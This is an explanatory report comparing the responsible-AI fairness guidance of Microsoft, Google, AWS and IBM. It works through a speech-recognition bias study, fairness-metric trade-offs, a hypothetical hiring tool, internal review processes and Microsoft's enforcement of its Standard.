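When Microsoft announced the Standard, it cited an evaluation of this kind by researchers outside the companies whose products were tested. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested speech-to-text systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. They matched 2,141 clips of Black speakers with the same number of clips of white speakers, so that the two sets were similar in speakers' age and gender and in clip length. The clips totaled 19.8 hours.

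For each clip, they compared the system's transcript with one by human experts. The word error rate is the number of words the system substituted, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words in the human transcript.

| Test | Black speakers | White speakers | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five systems | 35% | 19% | 16 points | 1.8 |
| Apple (highest error rates) | 45% | 23% | 22 points | 2.0 |
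| Microsoft (lowest error rates) | 27% | 15% | 12 points | 1.8 |
| Microsoft, identical short phrases | 13% | 7% | 6 points | 1.9 |

Apple's absolute gap was nearly twice Microsoft's, but their ratios were close, so a company that wanted to look better than its competitors would have had reason to prefer one measure over the other. Averages also understated how often the systems became useless. Koenecke and colleagues averaged the five systems' error rates for each clip and found that the average exceeded 50 percent for 23 percent of the clips of Black speakers and 1.6 percent of the clips of white speakers.

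The study supports the Standard's requirement to consider factors in combination, in this case race and gender. The average error rate was 41 percent for Black men and 30 percent for Black women, compared with 21 percent for white men and 17 percent for white women. Grouping speakers by race also hid differences between places. The median error rate for Black speakers was 38 percent in Princeville, North Carolina, but 20 percent in Rochester, New York, close to the 18 percent for white speakers in Sacramento. Speakers in Princeville used the most features of African American Vernacular English and those in Rochester the fewest, which suggests that dialect explains part of the pattern.

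Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the source of the gap, and their method shows why F1 requires teams to choose components to evaluate as well as the whole system. Vocabulary was not the cause, since the systems could produce 98 to 99 percent of the words each group spoke. Grammar was also an unlikely cause. The researchers could not test the companies' own language models, which predict the next word, but the Black speakers' words were easier on average for three public models to predict. The researchers also compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, and the error rates for Black speakers were still about twice as high.

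The researchers concluded that the problem lay mainly in the acoustic models, which interpret sound, probably because companies had trained them on too few recordings of Black speakers. Background noise was not an obvious cause, since the researchers had chosen interviews with generally good audio. Regional speech could account for some of the difference, because all the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States.

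The choice of test data also affects whether a system passes. Under the invented criteria above, Microsoft's recognizer would fail both tests on the interviews, with a 27 percent error rate and a 12-point gap. On the identical short phrases, it would meet the 15 percent error ceiling but exceed the 5-point maximum gap by one point. A team could therefore come close to passing by choosing easy test material, without improving the system. F1 requires the team to describe its test data, which at least lets a reviewer notice such a choice.

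Microsoft wrote in 2022 that the Standard "records the pattern we followed" to improve its speech recognition after the study. The company sought more recordings and a sociolinguist's advice, found that it had to work out how to collect data from communities respectfully, and learned to involve experts early. Similarly, F1 requires teams to collect data to close gaps, and the Standard recommends working with specialists and members of the groups concerned.

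The announcement described a change of process but included no new error rates, so it doesn't show how much the gap narrowed. Microsoft later published some of its testing in *Speech-to-text fairness information*, which describes assessments by age and gender that the speech team designed with outside sociolinguists. The page acknowledges that performance can also vary with race, ethnicity and region but describes no assessments for those factors, even though race was the subject of the 2020 study.

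A more recent product gives customers even less evidence. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 Model Card* (2026) states that the speech model works reliably "across accents, speaking styles, and noisy environments." It reports results across 60 languages and second place on a public ranking for English, but no error rates by demographic group. Results across many languages are poor evidence about accents. The model card relies partly on a set of test recordings called FLEURS, and *Connecting the Dots*, by Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, reports that the English in FLEURS is mainstream US English.

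Microsoft may have run the tests even though it published no figures. F1 requires a team to publish only shortfalls against its own targets, so a team whose product met every target would have nothing to report. The team does not have to publish the targets either, so a customer who finds no warning cannot tell whether the product passed a strict test or a lenient one. F2 is more demanding because teams must publish any remaining differences in allocation rates, even those within the target.

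Product teams have good reason to keep testing, because newer systems seem unlikely to close accent gaps on their own. Metzger and colleagues ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings and compared standard accents with the accent that fared worst in each set. The average gaps ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and only two of the eight sets showed a statistically significant decline over time. Many of the speakers had learned English as a second language, so this is not a repeat of the 2020 study.

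Speech recognition also continued to work less well for Black Americans in at least one medical setting. In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) studied conversations between patients and nurses in home healthcare. Amazon's general transcription service had a median error rate of 50 percent for Black patients and 33 percent for white patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*.

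### Equal allocation and unequal need

For F2, the team compares the rates at which groups receive a resource or opportunity, rather than how often the system makes mistakes for each group. The team must set a maximum difference between those rates, again in absolute or relative terms. Unlike F1, F2 does not require a minimum level, so a system that gave hardly anyone a bed could pass if the rate was equally low for every group.

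In another hypothetical example, a hospital has two groups of 500 patients and gives 200 beds to each group. Every bed goes to someone who needs it.

| | Group 1 (invented) | Group 2 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| Patients who need a bed | 200 | 300 |
| Patients who get a bed, all of them in need | 200 | 200 |
| Allocation rate | 40% | 40% |
| Patients in need who go without | 0 | 100 |

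The allocation rates are identical, so the system meets any maximum difference the team could have set under F2. But everyone in group 1 who needs a bed gets one, while a third of those in group 2 who need one do not.

The hospital could instead allocate the same 400 beds by need. With 500 patients in need, it could serve 80 percent of those in each group, giving 160 beds to group 1 and 240 to group 2. The allocation rates would then be 32 and 48 percent. A team that had set a maximum difference of 5 points would fail its own criterion with this 16-point gap, even though the hospital served patients in need at the same rate in both groups.

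Equal rates therefore do not guarantee fairness when groups differ in need. They make more sense when the records of need may be wrong. Suppose 300 patients in group 1 also needed a bed, but doctors recorded only 200 of them because the others could not afford an examination. The original allocation would then serve two-thirds of the needy patients in each group, and equal rates would have protected group 1 from the faulty records. A team cannot tell from the allocation rates alone whether the groups differ in need or the records are wrong.

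F2 handles such cases by letting teams explain a gap with justifiable factors. A team that distributed beds by need could record the difference in need as the reason for its 16-point gap and publish both the gap and the reason. Unlike F1, F2 gives no examples of acceptable factors. The explanation is only as reliable as the team's evidence about need, which is in doubt when past records reflect unequal access.

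### Why common fairness measures conflict

The hospital's difficulty is mathematical and does not come from careless design. Call the share of a group's patients who need a bed *p*. Let *t* be the share of needy patients who get a bed, and *f* the share of other patients who get one. The group's allocation rate is then:

*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*

If the system is equally accurate for both groups, so that *t* and *f* are the same in each, the allocation rates differ by (*t* − *f*) times the difference in need. The rates are equal only if the groups have the same level of need or if *t* equals *f*, which means a patient's need doesn't affect their chance of getting a bed. The computer scientist Nisarg Shah proves this result in general in his lecture slides.

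Allowing some difference in allocation rates between the groups does not help much. In the example, need is 40 percent in one group and 60 percent in the other, a difference of 20 points. To make equally accurate decisions for both groups with allocation rates within 5 points of each other, the hospital would have to keep *t* and *f* within 25 points of each other. For example, it might give beds to 60 percent of the patients who need them and 35 percent of those who do not, which few hospitals would accept.

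A better-known theorem concerns systems that produce probabilities instead of decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, examined three conditions that people commonly expect of a fair score:

- **Calibration within groups:** Among the people in each group with a score of 70 percent, 70 percent turn out to have the property that the score predicts.
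- **Balance for the positive class:** People who have the property get the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** People who do not have the property get the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the property is equally common in both groups. The bed example shows why. Let *x* be the average score of patients who need a bed and *y* the average score of those who do not, and suppose both averages are the same in each group. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its share of patients in need, which gives two equations:

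- Group 1: 0.4*x* + 0.6*y* = 0.4
- Group 2: 0.6*x* + 0.4*y* = 0.6

The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. The system would have to predict every patient's need with certainty, scoring those in need at 100 percent and all others at zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups are nearly equal in need. The result holds for scores from any source, so it applies to human judges and doctors as much as to software.

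The theorem helps explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will be arrested again. Critics found that it wrongly labeled Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Defenders replied that a given score meant the same probability of rearrest for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the critics found a failure of balance, while the defenders showed calibration. Both sides could be right, and no imperfect tool can satisfy both when groups have different rearrest rates.

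A product team therefore has to choose which fairness measure to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately do not recommend one. F2 settles part of the question by specifying allocation rates, while F1 leaves the metric to the team. Suppose a bed-allocation team chose under F1 to equalize, across groups, both the share of needy patients who get beds and the share of other patients who do. Its F1 and F2 targets would then conflict whenever the groups' rates of need differed. The Standard warns about tradeoffs between reducing differences and overall performance, but it does not mention that two fairness targets can be incompatible. Teams that do not know this may spend months redesigning a system to meet targets that are mathematically impossible to meet together.

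### The low-income patients under F1 and F2

In the hospital example, the guide's prompts rule out a quality-of-service harm to low-income patients. The imaginary team still considers both F1 and F2 when it chooses a mitigation, and finds that each fits the problem fairly well. It selects F2 as the better fit because HEROS allocates healthcare resources.

To use invented numbers, suppose all patients need six days in hospital after an operation. Low-income patients have usually gone home after four because of the cost, while the others have stayed for six. HEROS learns from these records and predicts four days for low-income patients and six for the others. The team may or may not notice a problem, depending on what it measures.

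| What the team compares | Low-income patients | Other patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: prediction against recorded stay | No error | No error | No gap |
| F1: prediction against days needed | 2 days too short | No error | 2-day gap |
| F2: share of patients who get a bed | 100% | 100% | No gap |
| F2: days in a bed | 4 | 6 | 2-day gap |

Under either goal, whether the team finds the harm depends on what it measures. Under F1, it must compare the predictions with what patients needed. The recorded stays do not contain this information, so the team would need another source, perhaps doctors' judgments of when each patient was fit to leave. Under F2, the team must count days in a bed instead of patients. The team would miss the harm if it made the obvious choices, which are to use the recorded stays for F1 and to count who gets a bed for F2.

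Even if low-income patients later began to stay for the full six days, the team could miss the problem in an F1 test on the new records if it recorded only the size of each error. Suppose HEROS was also off by two days for other patients, but was too high as often as too low. The average error size would be two days for both groups, although only the low-income patients would consistently lose bed time.

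The data check could also falsely reassure a team. F1 and F2 require teams to assess how well their data include each group. HEROS might have been trained on records from thousands of low-income patients, but it would still learn the same short stays from them. The guide's description of the training data does not mention income, so the team would first have to find a way to identify these patients, which is often difficult for product teams.

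Another risk of the justifiable-factors step is that a team could correctly attribute the shorter predictions to a history of short stays, when that history is itself the injustice. The guide's example handles this better than the Standard's wording requires. Its imaginary team promises to reconsider the design if it finds disparities in either the predicted lengths of stay or the allocation of resources, and a prediction of four days for one group and six for the other would count as a disparity.

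### Representation without a number

F3 requires much of the same work. The team chooses groups and components, writes and carries out an evaluation plan, reconsiders the design and informs customers of the risks. Teams do not have to choose metrics, set release criteria, check how well their data include the groups or record justifiable factors.

A team might, for example, ask an image generator for 1,000 pictures of people at work and have reviewers count those that stereotype someone. If the reviewers found 12, the team would have to document the result and try to reduce the number. F3 sets no maximum for release, so the team could set its own limit but would not need one to comply.

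It is hard to say what share of men an image search should show. One of the guide's examples is a search for "chief executive officer" that returns mostly men. The guide suggests modifying the system to provide "more representative outputs" but does not specify what the outputs should represent. Suppose 90 of the first 100 pictures show men, in a country where men hold 70 percent of such jobs. One team might aim for 70 to match the current workforce, while another might aim for 50 to avoid reinforcing the existing imbalance. Neither target would measure how the pictures portray the women they include.

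It can even be unclear whether F3 applies. The goal covers systems whose outputs represent people, but Microsoft's example of erasure in HEROS is an input, a gender category limited to male or female. A team that read F3 literally might mark it as not applicable and not test for erasure.

The Standard recommends that teams consult researchers, specialists and members of the groups concerned. It also suggests red teaming and CheckList, a tool for testing language software with batches of sample inputs. For redesign, it advises teams to mitigate the risks they can, set up ways for people to give feedback and plan how to deal with problems that emerge. It gives this advice because it considers the state of the art in mitigating these risks "less advanced" than it is for differences in quality of service or harms of allocation.

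That was a fair reason in 2022 not to expect teams to eliminate every harmful output. It does not fully explain the missing release criteria, because a team can measure a problem before it knows how to fix it, and F1 already allows for gaps that remain after redesign. Under F3, teams may instead get much of the evidence after release, from complaints by people the system has misrepresented.

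## How guides from Google, Amazon and IBM compare

Google, Amazon and IBM also publish guides for teams that build AI products. These guides are voluntary, unlike Microsoft's 2022 Standard, which binds the company's own staff.

The *People + AI Guidebook*, from Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR), is for product managers and user-experience designers. PAIR published the original edition on May 8, 2019, with input from more than a hundred people, some of them from Google's product teams. Each of the six chapters comes with a worksheet.

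The *Responsible AI Lens* from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, is dated November 19, 2025. It has eight focus areas, each with questions for the team and "best practices" that answer them.

IBM's *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is a booklet of about fifty pages. It follows an imaginary team building a voice assistant for hotel rooms.

| | Google PAIR | AWS | IBM |
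|---|---|---|---|
| Who must use the guide | No one | No one, though separate terms bind AWS customers | No one, though IBM staff have a separate internal review |
| What fairness involves | Suitable data, unbiased labels, fair treatment of data workers | Considering the impact on different groups | Minimizing bias and including a diverse population |
| Evidence | Study of the data, expert advice, work with labelers | Measured gaps between groups, paired tests, checks for stereotypes | Team reviews, monitoring, user feedback |
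| Who reviews the answers | Up to the team, since the exercises are optional | Stakeholders in the release | The team itself |
| If a target is missed | No fixed consequence, since the exercises are optional | Record the limits and reconsider the release | Trace and reduce the bias; the guide sets no numerical target |

### Advice to customers and rules for staff

AWS is the most explicit about whether its guide, the Lens, is binding. It tells readers to treat the contents as "considerations, not recommendations or requirements" and not to use the guide as a compliance checklist. Builders decide which questions are relevant. The Lens is for products with a specific use, so it would suit a tool that ranks job applicants but not a general-purpose model like those Amazon develops.

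Customers do face one binding rule. In the policy for its AI and machine-learning services, AWS requires anyone who uses them for "consequential decisions", such as hiring or dismissing employees, to evaluate the risks and put suitable human oversight, testing and other safeguards in place. A company that built an applicant-ranking tool on these services would therefore have to follow the policy, even though it could ignore the Lens. The clause doesn't specify a fairness measure or an acceptable gap between groups, so the company would still have to decide what to test.

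Amazon's *Our approach* states that the company gives responsible-AI tools and services to both its staff and its customers. Amazon Science's *Building trust into AI* describes an internal process that covers a model's initial training, later training, evaluation and most serious risks, with more than 70 tools and tens of thousands of hours of staff training. Neither document shows what Amazon requires of its own teams, such as which questions they must answer about fairness or how large a gap would delay a launch. In a transparency report on the OECD's website, Amazon also describes automated tests, expert red teaming and new evaluations before major updates. That passage concerns its most capable models, whose risks differ from those of a hiring product.

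IBM's booklet is likewise "intended for general guidance only." It advises readers to follow "your company's business conduct guidelines," which suggests that IBM expected people at other companies to use it. IBM separately reviews its own projects. It has published its principles and an outline of this review, but the outline omits the form and the full list of questions.

Google's data worksheet tells teams to use its exercises "as needed." Google employees contributed to the Guidebook, but they don't necessarily have to follow it. The Guidebook is good evidence of Google's design advice, but it reveals little about which approvals a Google team needs before a launch, because the company's internal rules determine those.

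### What the companies mean by fairness

AWS defines fairness in the Lens as "considering impacts on different groups of stakeholders." Read literally, a team could meet this definition by thinking about the impacts and changing nothing. The detailed instructions are much more demanding. AWS's *RAIRC03-BP02 Measure fairness as unwanted bias across stakeholder groups* covers three things:

- **Individual fairness:** Similar people get similar treatment regardless of their demographic characteristics.
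- **Group fairness:** The system performs similarly well for different groups.
- **Representational fairness:** The outputs do not reinforce stereotypes or misrepresent groups.

The second and third resemble Microsoft's goals for quality of service and representation. Microsoft's three fairness goals all concern groups, so none directly matches individual fairness. Individual fairness matters in hiring because a rejected applicant usually wants to know why someone with the same qualifications got an interview, and a group average doesn't show why.

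IBM states on its current website that AI systems should "operate fairly within their intended context," which is a circular definition of fairness. IBM is more concrete in the 2022 booklet, where it describes a responsible team's task as minimizing bias through continuing research and data that represent a diverse population. It also acknowledges that no team can remove bias completely.

IBM also attributes much of the problem to the people who build the system. Its booklet defines fifteen unconscious biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes. A team convinced that its applicant-ranking tool is fairer than human recruiters might test it only on the jobs where it does well. Microsoft's fairness goals have no similar list. A team could recognize all fifteen biases in itself and still not know whether its tool ranks women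 lower than men.

Google PAIR's *Data Collection + Evaluation*, the Guidebook's chapter on data, opens with five questions, including one about preventing bias in labels and another that reads "Are we treating data workers fairly?" The question about data workers extends fairness to the people who prepare the data, whom the other companies' definitions do not mention by name. These workers could legitimately complain about low pay even if the finished product treated every applicant equally.

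### Applying the guides to a tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company wants software to rank applications for customer-service jobs, so that recruiters interview only the people near the top. The software can learn from several years of the company's past applications. All figures below are invented.

#### Google: checking the labels

Google's chapter includes the question "How can we work with labelers to prevent errors and bias in datasets". Labelers are people who mark examples for a model to learn from. Here they would read old applications and mark each one as strong or weak.

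The team might first give two labelers the same 200 applications. If they agree on 190, the labels look reliable. The team should also check which applications the labelers mark as weak. Suppose both labelers rate as strong about 60 percent of applications from people who have worked continuously, but only 30 percent from people who have taken a career break. If more women than men have taken breaks to look after children, the model will learn to rank women lower. High agreement would not reveal this, because it comes partly from a prejudice the labelers share.

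The team could then ask an experienced recruiter whether people who have taken a break do the job any worse. If they don't, the team could rewrite the instructions, hide employment dates from the labelers and have them relabel the applications. It can do all this before training a model, when the problem is still easy to correct.

Google PAIR's worksheet for the chapter includes exercises on both steps, with about an hour for a conversation with an expert and about three hours for designing the labelers' task. In another exercise of about an hour, the team writes headlines about data disasters, similar to the negative news story in Microsoft's guide. A headline such as "Hiring software rejects mothers" might have led this team to look at career breaks in the first place.

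#### AWS: testing pairs and groups

AWS suggests "testing your system on pairs of similar inputs that differ only in demographic attributes." The team could take 200 applications from men and copy each one with a woman's name, then run both versions through the finished model and see which reach the shortlist.

Suppose the result changes in 30 of the 200 pairs, and the man's version does better in 24 of those. If the names had only a random effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 700 tests. The team would have strong evidence that the model responds to gender and could examine the 30 pairs to find out how.

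The team would learn less if the model passed. Both versions of an application contain the same career break, so a model that penalizes breaks would treat them identically and pass, but it would still rank women lower in practice because they take more career breaks. The team therefore also needs to compare the model's results across real groups of applicants, as AWS recommends.

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and independent assessors judge half of each group to be qualified. The tool shortlists 60 qualified men, 40 qualified women and 10 unqualified people from each group. AWS mentions several measures the team could use, and they give very different impressions of the same shortlist.

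| Measure | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants shortlisted (demographic parity compares these) | 35% | 25% | 10 points |
| Share of qualified applicants shortlisted (recall, which equal opportunity compares) | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Share of unqualified applicants shortlisted (equalized odds compares these as well as recall) | 10% | 10% | None |
| Share of shortlisted people who are qualified (precision) | 86% | 80% | 6 points |
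| Share of applicants sorted correctly (accuracy) | 75% | 65% | 10 points |

If the team allowed a gap of up to 10 points, the tool would fail only on recall. A team that chose its measure after seeing the results could easily pick one that the tool passed. Recall should count most for this tool, because the most obvious injustice is that a qualified woman is less likely to get an interview than a qualified man.

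The calculation also depends on who decides which applicants are qualified. If the team used the biased labels from the earlier example, many qualified women would count as unqualified, and the gap in recall might disappear. Because AWS's measurements are only as accurate as the labels they use, the team would benefit from completing Google's exercise first.

AWS goes further than Microsoft on conflicts between fairness measures. It tells teams to identify which measures conflict in their system, choose which to prioritize and record why. AWS also recommends comparing combined groups, such as older women, and looking for stereotypes in the outputs. If the tool wrote a summary of each applicant, the team could check whether it called men "leaders" and women with the same experience "helpful".

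AWS rates the risk of skipping this fairness measurement as "High." The rating covers the risk to the builder's own project or business, not how badly the tool might harm applicants.

#### IBM: collecting feedback

One of IBM's questions for teams is "How do we best collect feedback from users in order to correct unintentional bias". For a tool that ranks job candidates, the obvious answer is a button that lets recruiters report a bad ranking.

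Relying on recruiters' complaints would miss much of the harm. Recruiters can complain about a poor candidate at the top of the list, but they rarely read the applications at the bottom, so they are unlikely to notice a good one there. The people with most reason to complain are the rejected applicants, who never use the tool and may not know that it exists. IBM's hotel example doesn't have this problem, because the guests who use the voice assistant also suffer from its mistakes. Microsoft's template is more helpful here because its stakeholder table has a prompt for people about whom a system makes predictions.

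A careful team could let applicants contest a decision. It could also have recruiters read a random sample of the applications the tool did not shortlist. The example above has 280 of these, including 60 from qualified women and 40 from qualified men. A sample of 56 would contain about 12 of the women and 8 of the men. That difference is too small to prove bias, but finding 20 qualified people among 56 rejections should lead the team to investigate further.

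### Who reviews the answers

Of the three companies, IBM gives the fullest account of internal review. Its governance article describes four roles. "Focal points" are trained employees in each business unit who are the first contact for ethical concerns and can escalate cases to a central, multidisciplinary board. A committee of senior executives oversees the board and helps decide how much risk the company will accept. A network of volunteers promotes the principles among colleagues. IBM created the board in 2019 as the AI Ethics Board and has since renamed it the Responsible Technology Board.

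IBM (2024) calls its review the Tech Ethics Use Case Assessment. Reviewers consider, for example, what kind of data a technology uses, who will use it and where, and whether a secondary use could cause harm. They then set "guardrails" for the project. One board member says the company assesses every AI use case this way.

For the applicant-ranking tool, reviewers might look at the old applications, the countries where recruiters will use the tool, and the chance that managers will later use its scores to decide whom to dismiss. They might forbid using the scores for dismissals and require a recruiter to read every application before rejecting it. IBM's outline doesn't mention measuring differences between groups, but its listed topics are only examples, and reviewers may well ask for such a measurement.

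IBM's process resembles Microsoft's system of local "champs" and a central office, but Microsoft publishes its triggers for referral, which include access to employment. In its 2024 account, IBM says only that focal points forward projects "as necessary," so an outsider cannot tell whether a hiring tool would always reach the board.

Focal points also approve low-risk projects themselves, which leaves the board more time for the rest. IBM's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* cites a case study by the research firm Gartner that lists four benefits of this arrangement, which concern the number of reviews, agreement on strategy, speed and the board's preparedness. All are useful to a large company, but none is evidence that the reviews made any product fairer.

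Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends that customers arrange a stakeholder review when a product misses its release criteria, but lets them decide whom to invite. A hiring company could include job applicants or only its own managers. Under the policy for AWS's AI services, customers must also provide information about their intended uses and compliance if AWS asks. This gives someone outside the product team a right to check, but that is weaker than a duty to inspect every hiring tool.

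### What happens when a tool misses its target

Suppose the hiring company had set a maximum gap of 5 percentage points between groups in the share of qualified applicants who reach the shortlist, and the actual gap is 20. AWS's *Address unmet release criteria* advises the team to choose a strategy for each missed criterion, document what it cannot fix, and review whether the business objectives still justify release given the remaining risks.

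The team might remove career breaks from the data and retrain the model, limit the tool to checking that applications are complete, or abandon it. It could also release the tool unchanged if the reviewers decided that faster hiring outweighed the remaining harm. AWS recommends documenting limitations but doesn't specify who should receive the document, whereas Microsoft requires teams to tell customers about certain remaining gaps.

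A team can also change the target. AWS's *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria* invites teams to reconsider their thresholds when meeting one criterion makes another harder to meet. This is sensible when the original threshold was a guess, but it also means that the hiring company could raise its limit from 5 points to 20 and pass. As a safeguard, AWS asks teams to record the final thresholds, the conflicts and the reasons for the decision for later auditors. Teams should also record the original threshold so that auditors can see whether it changed.

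IBM's booklet contains no threshold for bias, so a team has to decide for itself when bias is serious enough to act on. Once the team finds bias in the data, it should find out where the bias came from and how to reduce it. In the hotel example, the team discovers that the guest data it inherited have made the assistant biased, so it starts over and retrains the model on a larger, more diverse dataset. In an undated web version by IBM's design group, the team instead trains the existing model further.

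Either remedy might not work for the applicant-ranking tool. More decisions by the same recruiters would contain the same prejudice against career breaks, though more varied data might help if it came from employers who treated breaks differently. To find out whether a remedy had worked, the team would have to compare the groups again after retraining, a step that is missing from IBM's example.

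## The case for guides as binding requirements

When a company publishes only principles, each team decides what they mean and whether to act on them. A team can believe its product is fair without comparing how it treats different groups of users. People who favor binding requirements argue that many teams will make this comparison only if the company requires them to write down the results and get someone else to approve them.

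Some evidence suggests that principles change little by themselves. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios about ethical choices at work. Participants who had just been told to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, made much the same choices as the others. The scenarios were hypothetical, so the experiment can't show how a code affects a workplace over several years.

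A required form can set a minimum standard. Voluntary guides mostly reach teams that already want help, and a team that is behind schedule has the most reason to skip one. Microsoft's 2022 rules still required such a team to complete the template and get approval.

The form also leaves a record with names on it. Suppose a hospital finds that HEROS, Microsoft's fictional bed-allocation product, has been giving some patients too little time in bed. Managers could look up whether the team foresaw the problem, what it promised to do and who approved the plan. Reviewers have a reason to read carefully if they know their approval may be checked later.

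Finally, a deadline before development makes teams ask questions while the answers can still change the product. If the HEROS team learns in its first month that the hospital's records do not include income, it has time to look for another way to identify low-income patients. A week before launch, it would mainly have to choose between delaying the launch and releasing a product it has not tested on those patients.

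All of this assumes that people who have to complete a form will also think about it. Hospitals have tested that assumption on a large scale.

### The analogy with surgical checklists

Advocates of AI checklists often point to surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and later counts the needles and sponges.

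*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patient outcomes before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a surgical safety checklist. Deaths fell by almost half. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale after hospitals across the province adopted checklists.

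| | Eight countries, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Death rate before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complication rate before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Statistically significant? | Yes, both | No, neither |

After adjustment for differences between the patients, the Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise. That range includes a modest benefit, but not one as large as the 2009 study found.

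Neither study had a control group, so other changes in the hospitals could have affected both results. Ontario's hospitals also already had lower death rates, which left less to improve. But the way hospitals introduced the checklist may matter most. The eight hospitals in the first study worked with a research team that trained their staff and observed operations. Even there, staff carried out all six of the safety steps the researchers tracked in only 57 percent of operations, up from 34 percent.

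Ontario's government made hospitals report publicly how often they used the checklist, and they reported using it almost every time. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial that many had probably not really used it. If he was right, the requirement produced high reported compliance but little change in care.

The analogy is weaker still for impact assessments. Most items on a surgical checklist are specific actions that a colleague can see, such as counting the sponges, but it is much harder to see whether a product team has thought properly about who might be harmed. A requirement such as "compare error rates between groups" is closer to a surgical item, since a reviewer can ask for the numbers.

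Because hospitals also count deaths, the Ontario researchers could see that near-universal compliance had made no clear difference. Researchers who wanted to test a technology company's assessments in the same way would need to know how many people its products harmed before and after the company introduced the assessments. Microsoft publishes figures on how many reviews it carries out, which are more like the hospitals' compliance reports than their death counts.

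### How Microsoft enforces its Standard

Besides collecting forms, Microsoft has a central team that reviews Sensitive Uses and experts who review generative AI products before release. The counts below come from the company's transparency reports for 2025 and 2026.

| Type of review | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Uses | 2019 to June 2026 | More than 1,900 |
| Sensitive Uses | July 2025 to June 2026 | More than 450 |
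| Generative AI | 2024 | More than 1,300 |
| Generative AI | July 2025 to June 2026 | Nearly 2,500 |

The most recent year's count of Sensitive Uses was roughly double the average for earlier years, and generative AI reviews averaged about ten per working day. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), more than 30 percent of the year's Sensitive Use cases involved AI agents, which carry out tasks somewhat independently. Nearly 30 percent were products built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were for healthcare and life sciences.

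The large number of cases is good evidence that Microsoft's reviews are routine but weaker evidence that they are strict, because the company does not say how many ended in a refusal, a delay or a change to the product.

A review can change a product's design, as in Microsoft's account of Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. Reviewers saw a risk that the draft would not match the radiologist's findings, and the central team issued requirements. The product team then turned the feature off by default and kept drafts out of patients' records until a radiologist approved them. The team might have added the same safeguards on the basis of principles alone, but here it had to satisfy someone outside its own group.

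By the end of the tool's public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged. The drafts may have been good, or busy radiologists may have begun to trust them too readily. Microsoft says its healthcare reviews often look at such over-reliance. The case study doesn't compare the tool's accuracy for different groups of patients.

The requirements for Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings, are less strict than those for the radiology tool. The user must approve any action that sends or changes content, unless the original instructions gave permission.

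#### The internal workflow tool

Since September 2024, a dashboard in the internal workflow tool that Microsoft described in its 2025 report has tracked which parts of the company have started using the tool and which requirements they have completed. In an account of its IT department, which had more than 80 AI projects under way, Microsoft calls the tool a mandatory part of the assessment process. A team there can't ignore the guide unnoticed, because the tool shows which steps are missing.

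Microsoft's response to the European Union's AI Act is the clearest example of the benefits of a central system. The Act's first bans, on practices such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Microsoft used its central software to send engineering teams questions about whether any existing products might involve a banned practice. Experts read the answers and followed up on anything unclear. The questions then stayed in the workflow tool for new products. A company with only principles and voluntary guides would first have had to find out which AI systems it had.

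Managers in the IT department also argue that clear rules help engineers move faster. One told Microsoft that engineers held back at first because they did not know how to use AI responsibly, and that the process gave them confidence. This is plausible, but it is a manager's view in a promotional article, and engineers who found the process burdensome might describe it differently.

Binding rules cannot cover risks that nobody has noticed yet. Microsoft's central office partly fills this gap by issuing early guidance on new capabilities, such as agents that operate a computer, before it writes formal policy. Until that policy exists, teams depend on the judgment of the people they consult.

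### The 2026 redesign

The redesigned Standard includes policies that Microsoft had kept in separate documents. Microsoft says that more than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part in the redesign, and that it checked the new structure against more than 100 existing and proposed laws.

| | 2022 Standard | Redesigned Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Main divisions | Six principles and seventeen goals | A chapter for developers and a chapter for deployers |
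| How a team finds its requirements | It marks each goal as applicable or not | Core requirements apply to each type of technology, and particular scenarios add others |
| How the rules change | Microsoft issued separate guidance alongside them | Microsoft plans regular updates to the Standard itself |
| What outsiders can read | The requirements | A summary |

The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, including custom products for customers. It has separate requirements for models, platform services on which customers build their own products, and finished applications. The first core requirement for each is to "know" the technology, which means working out whether its capabilities or uses call for further checks.

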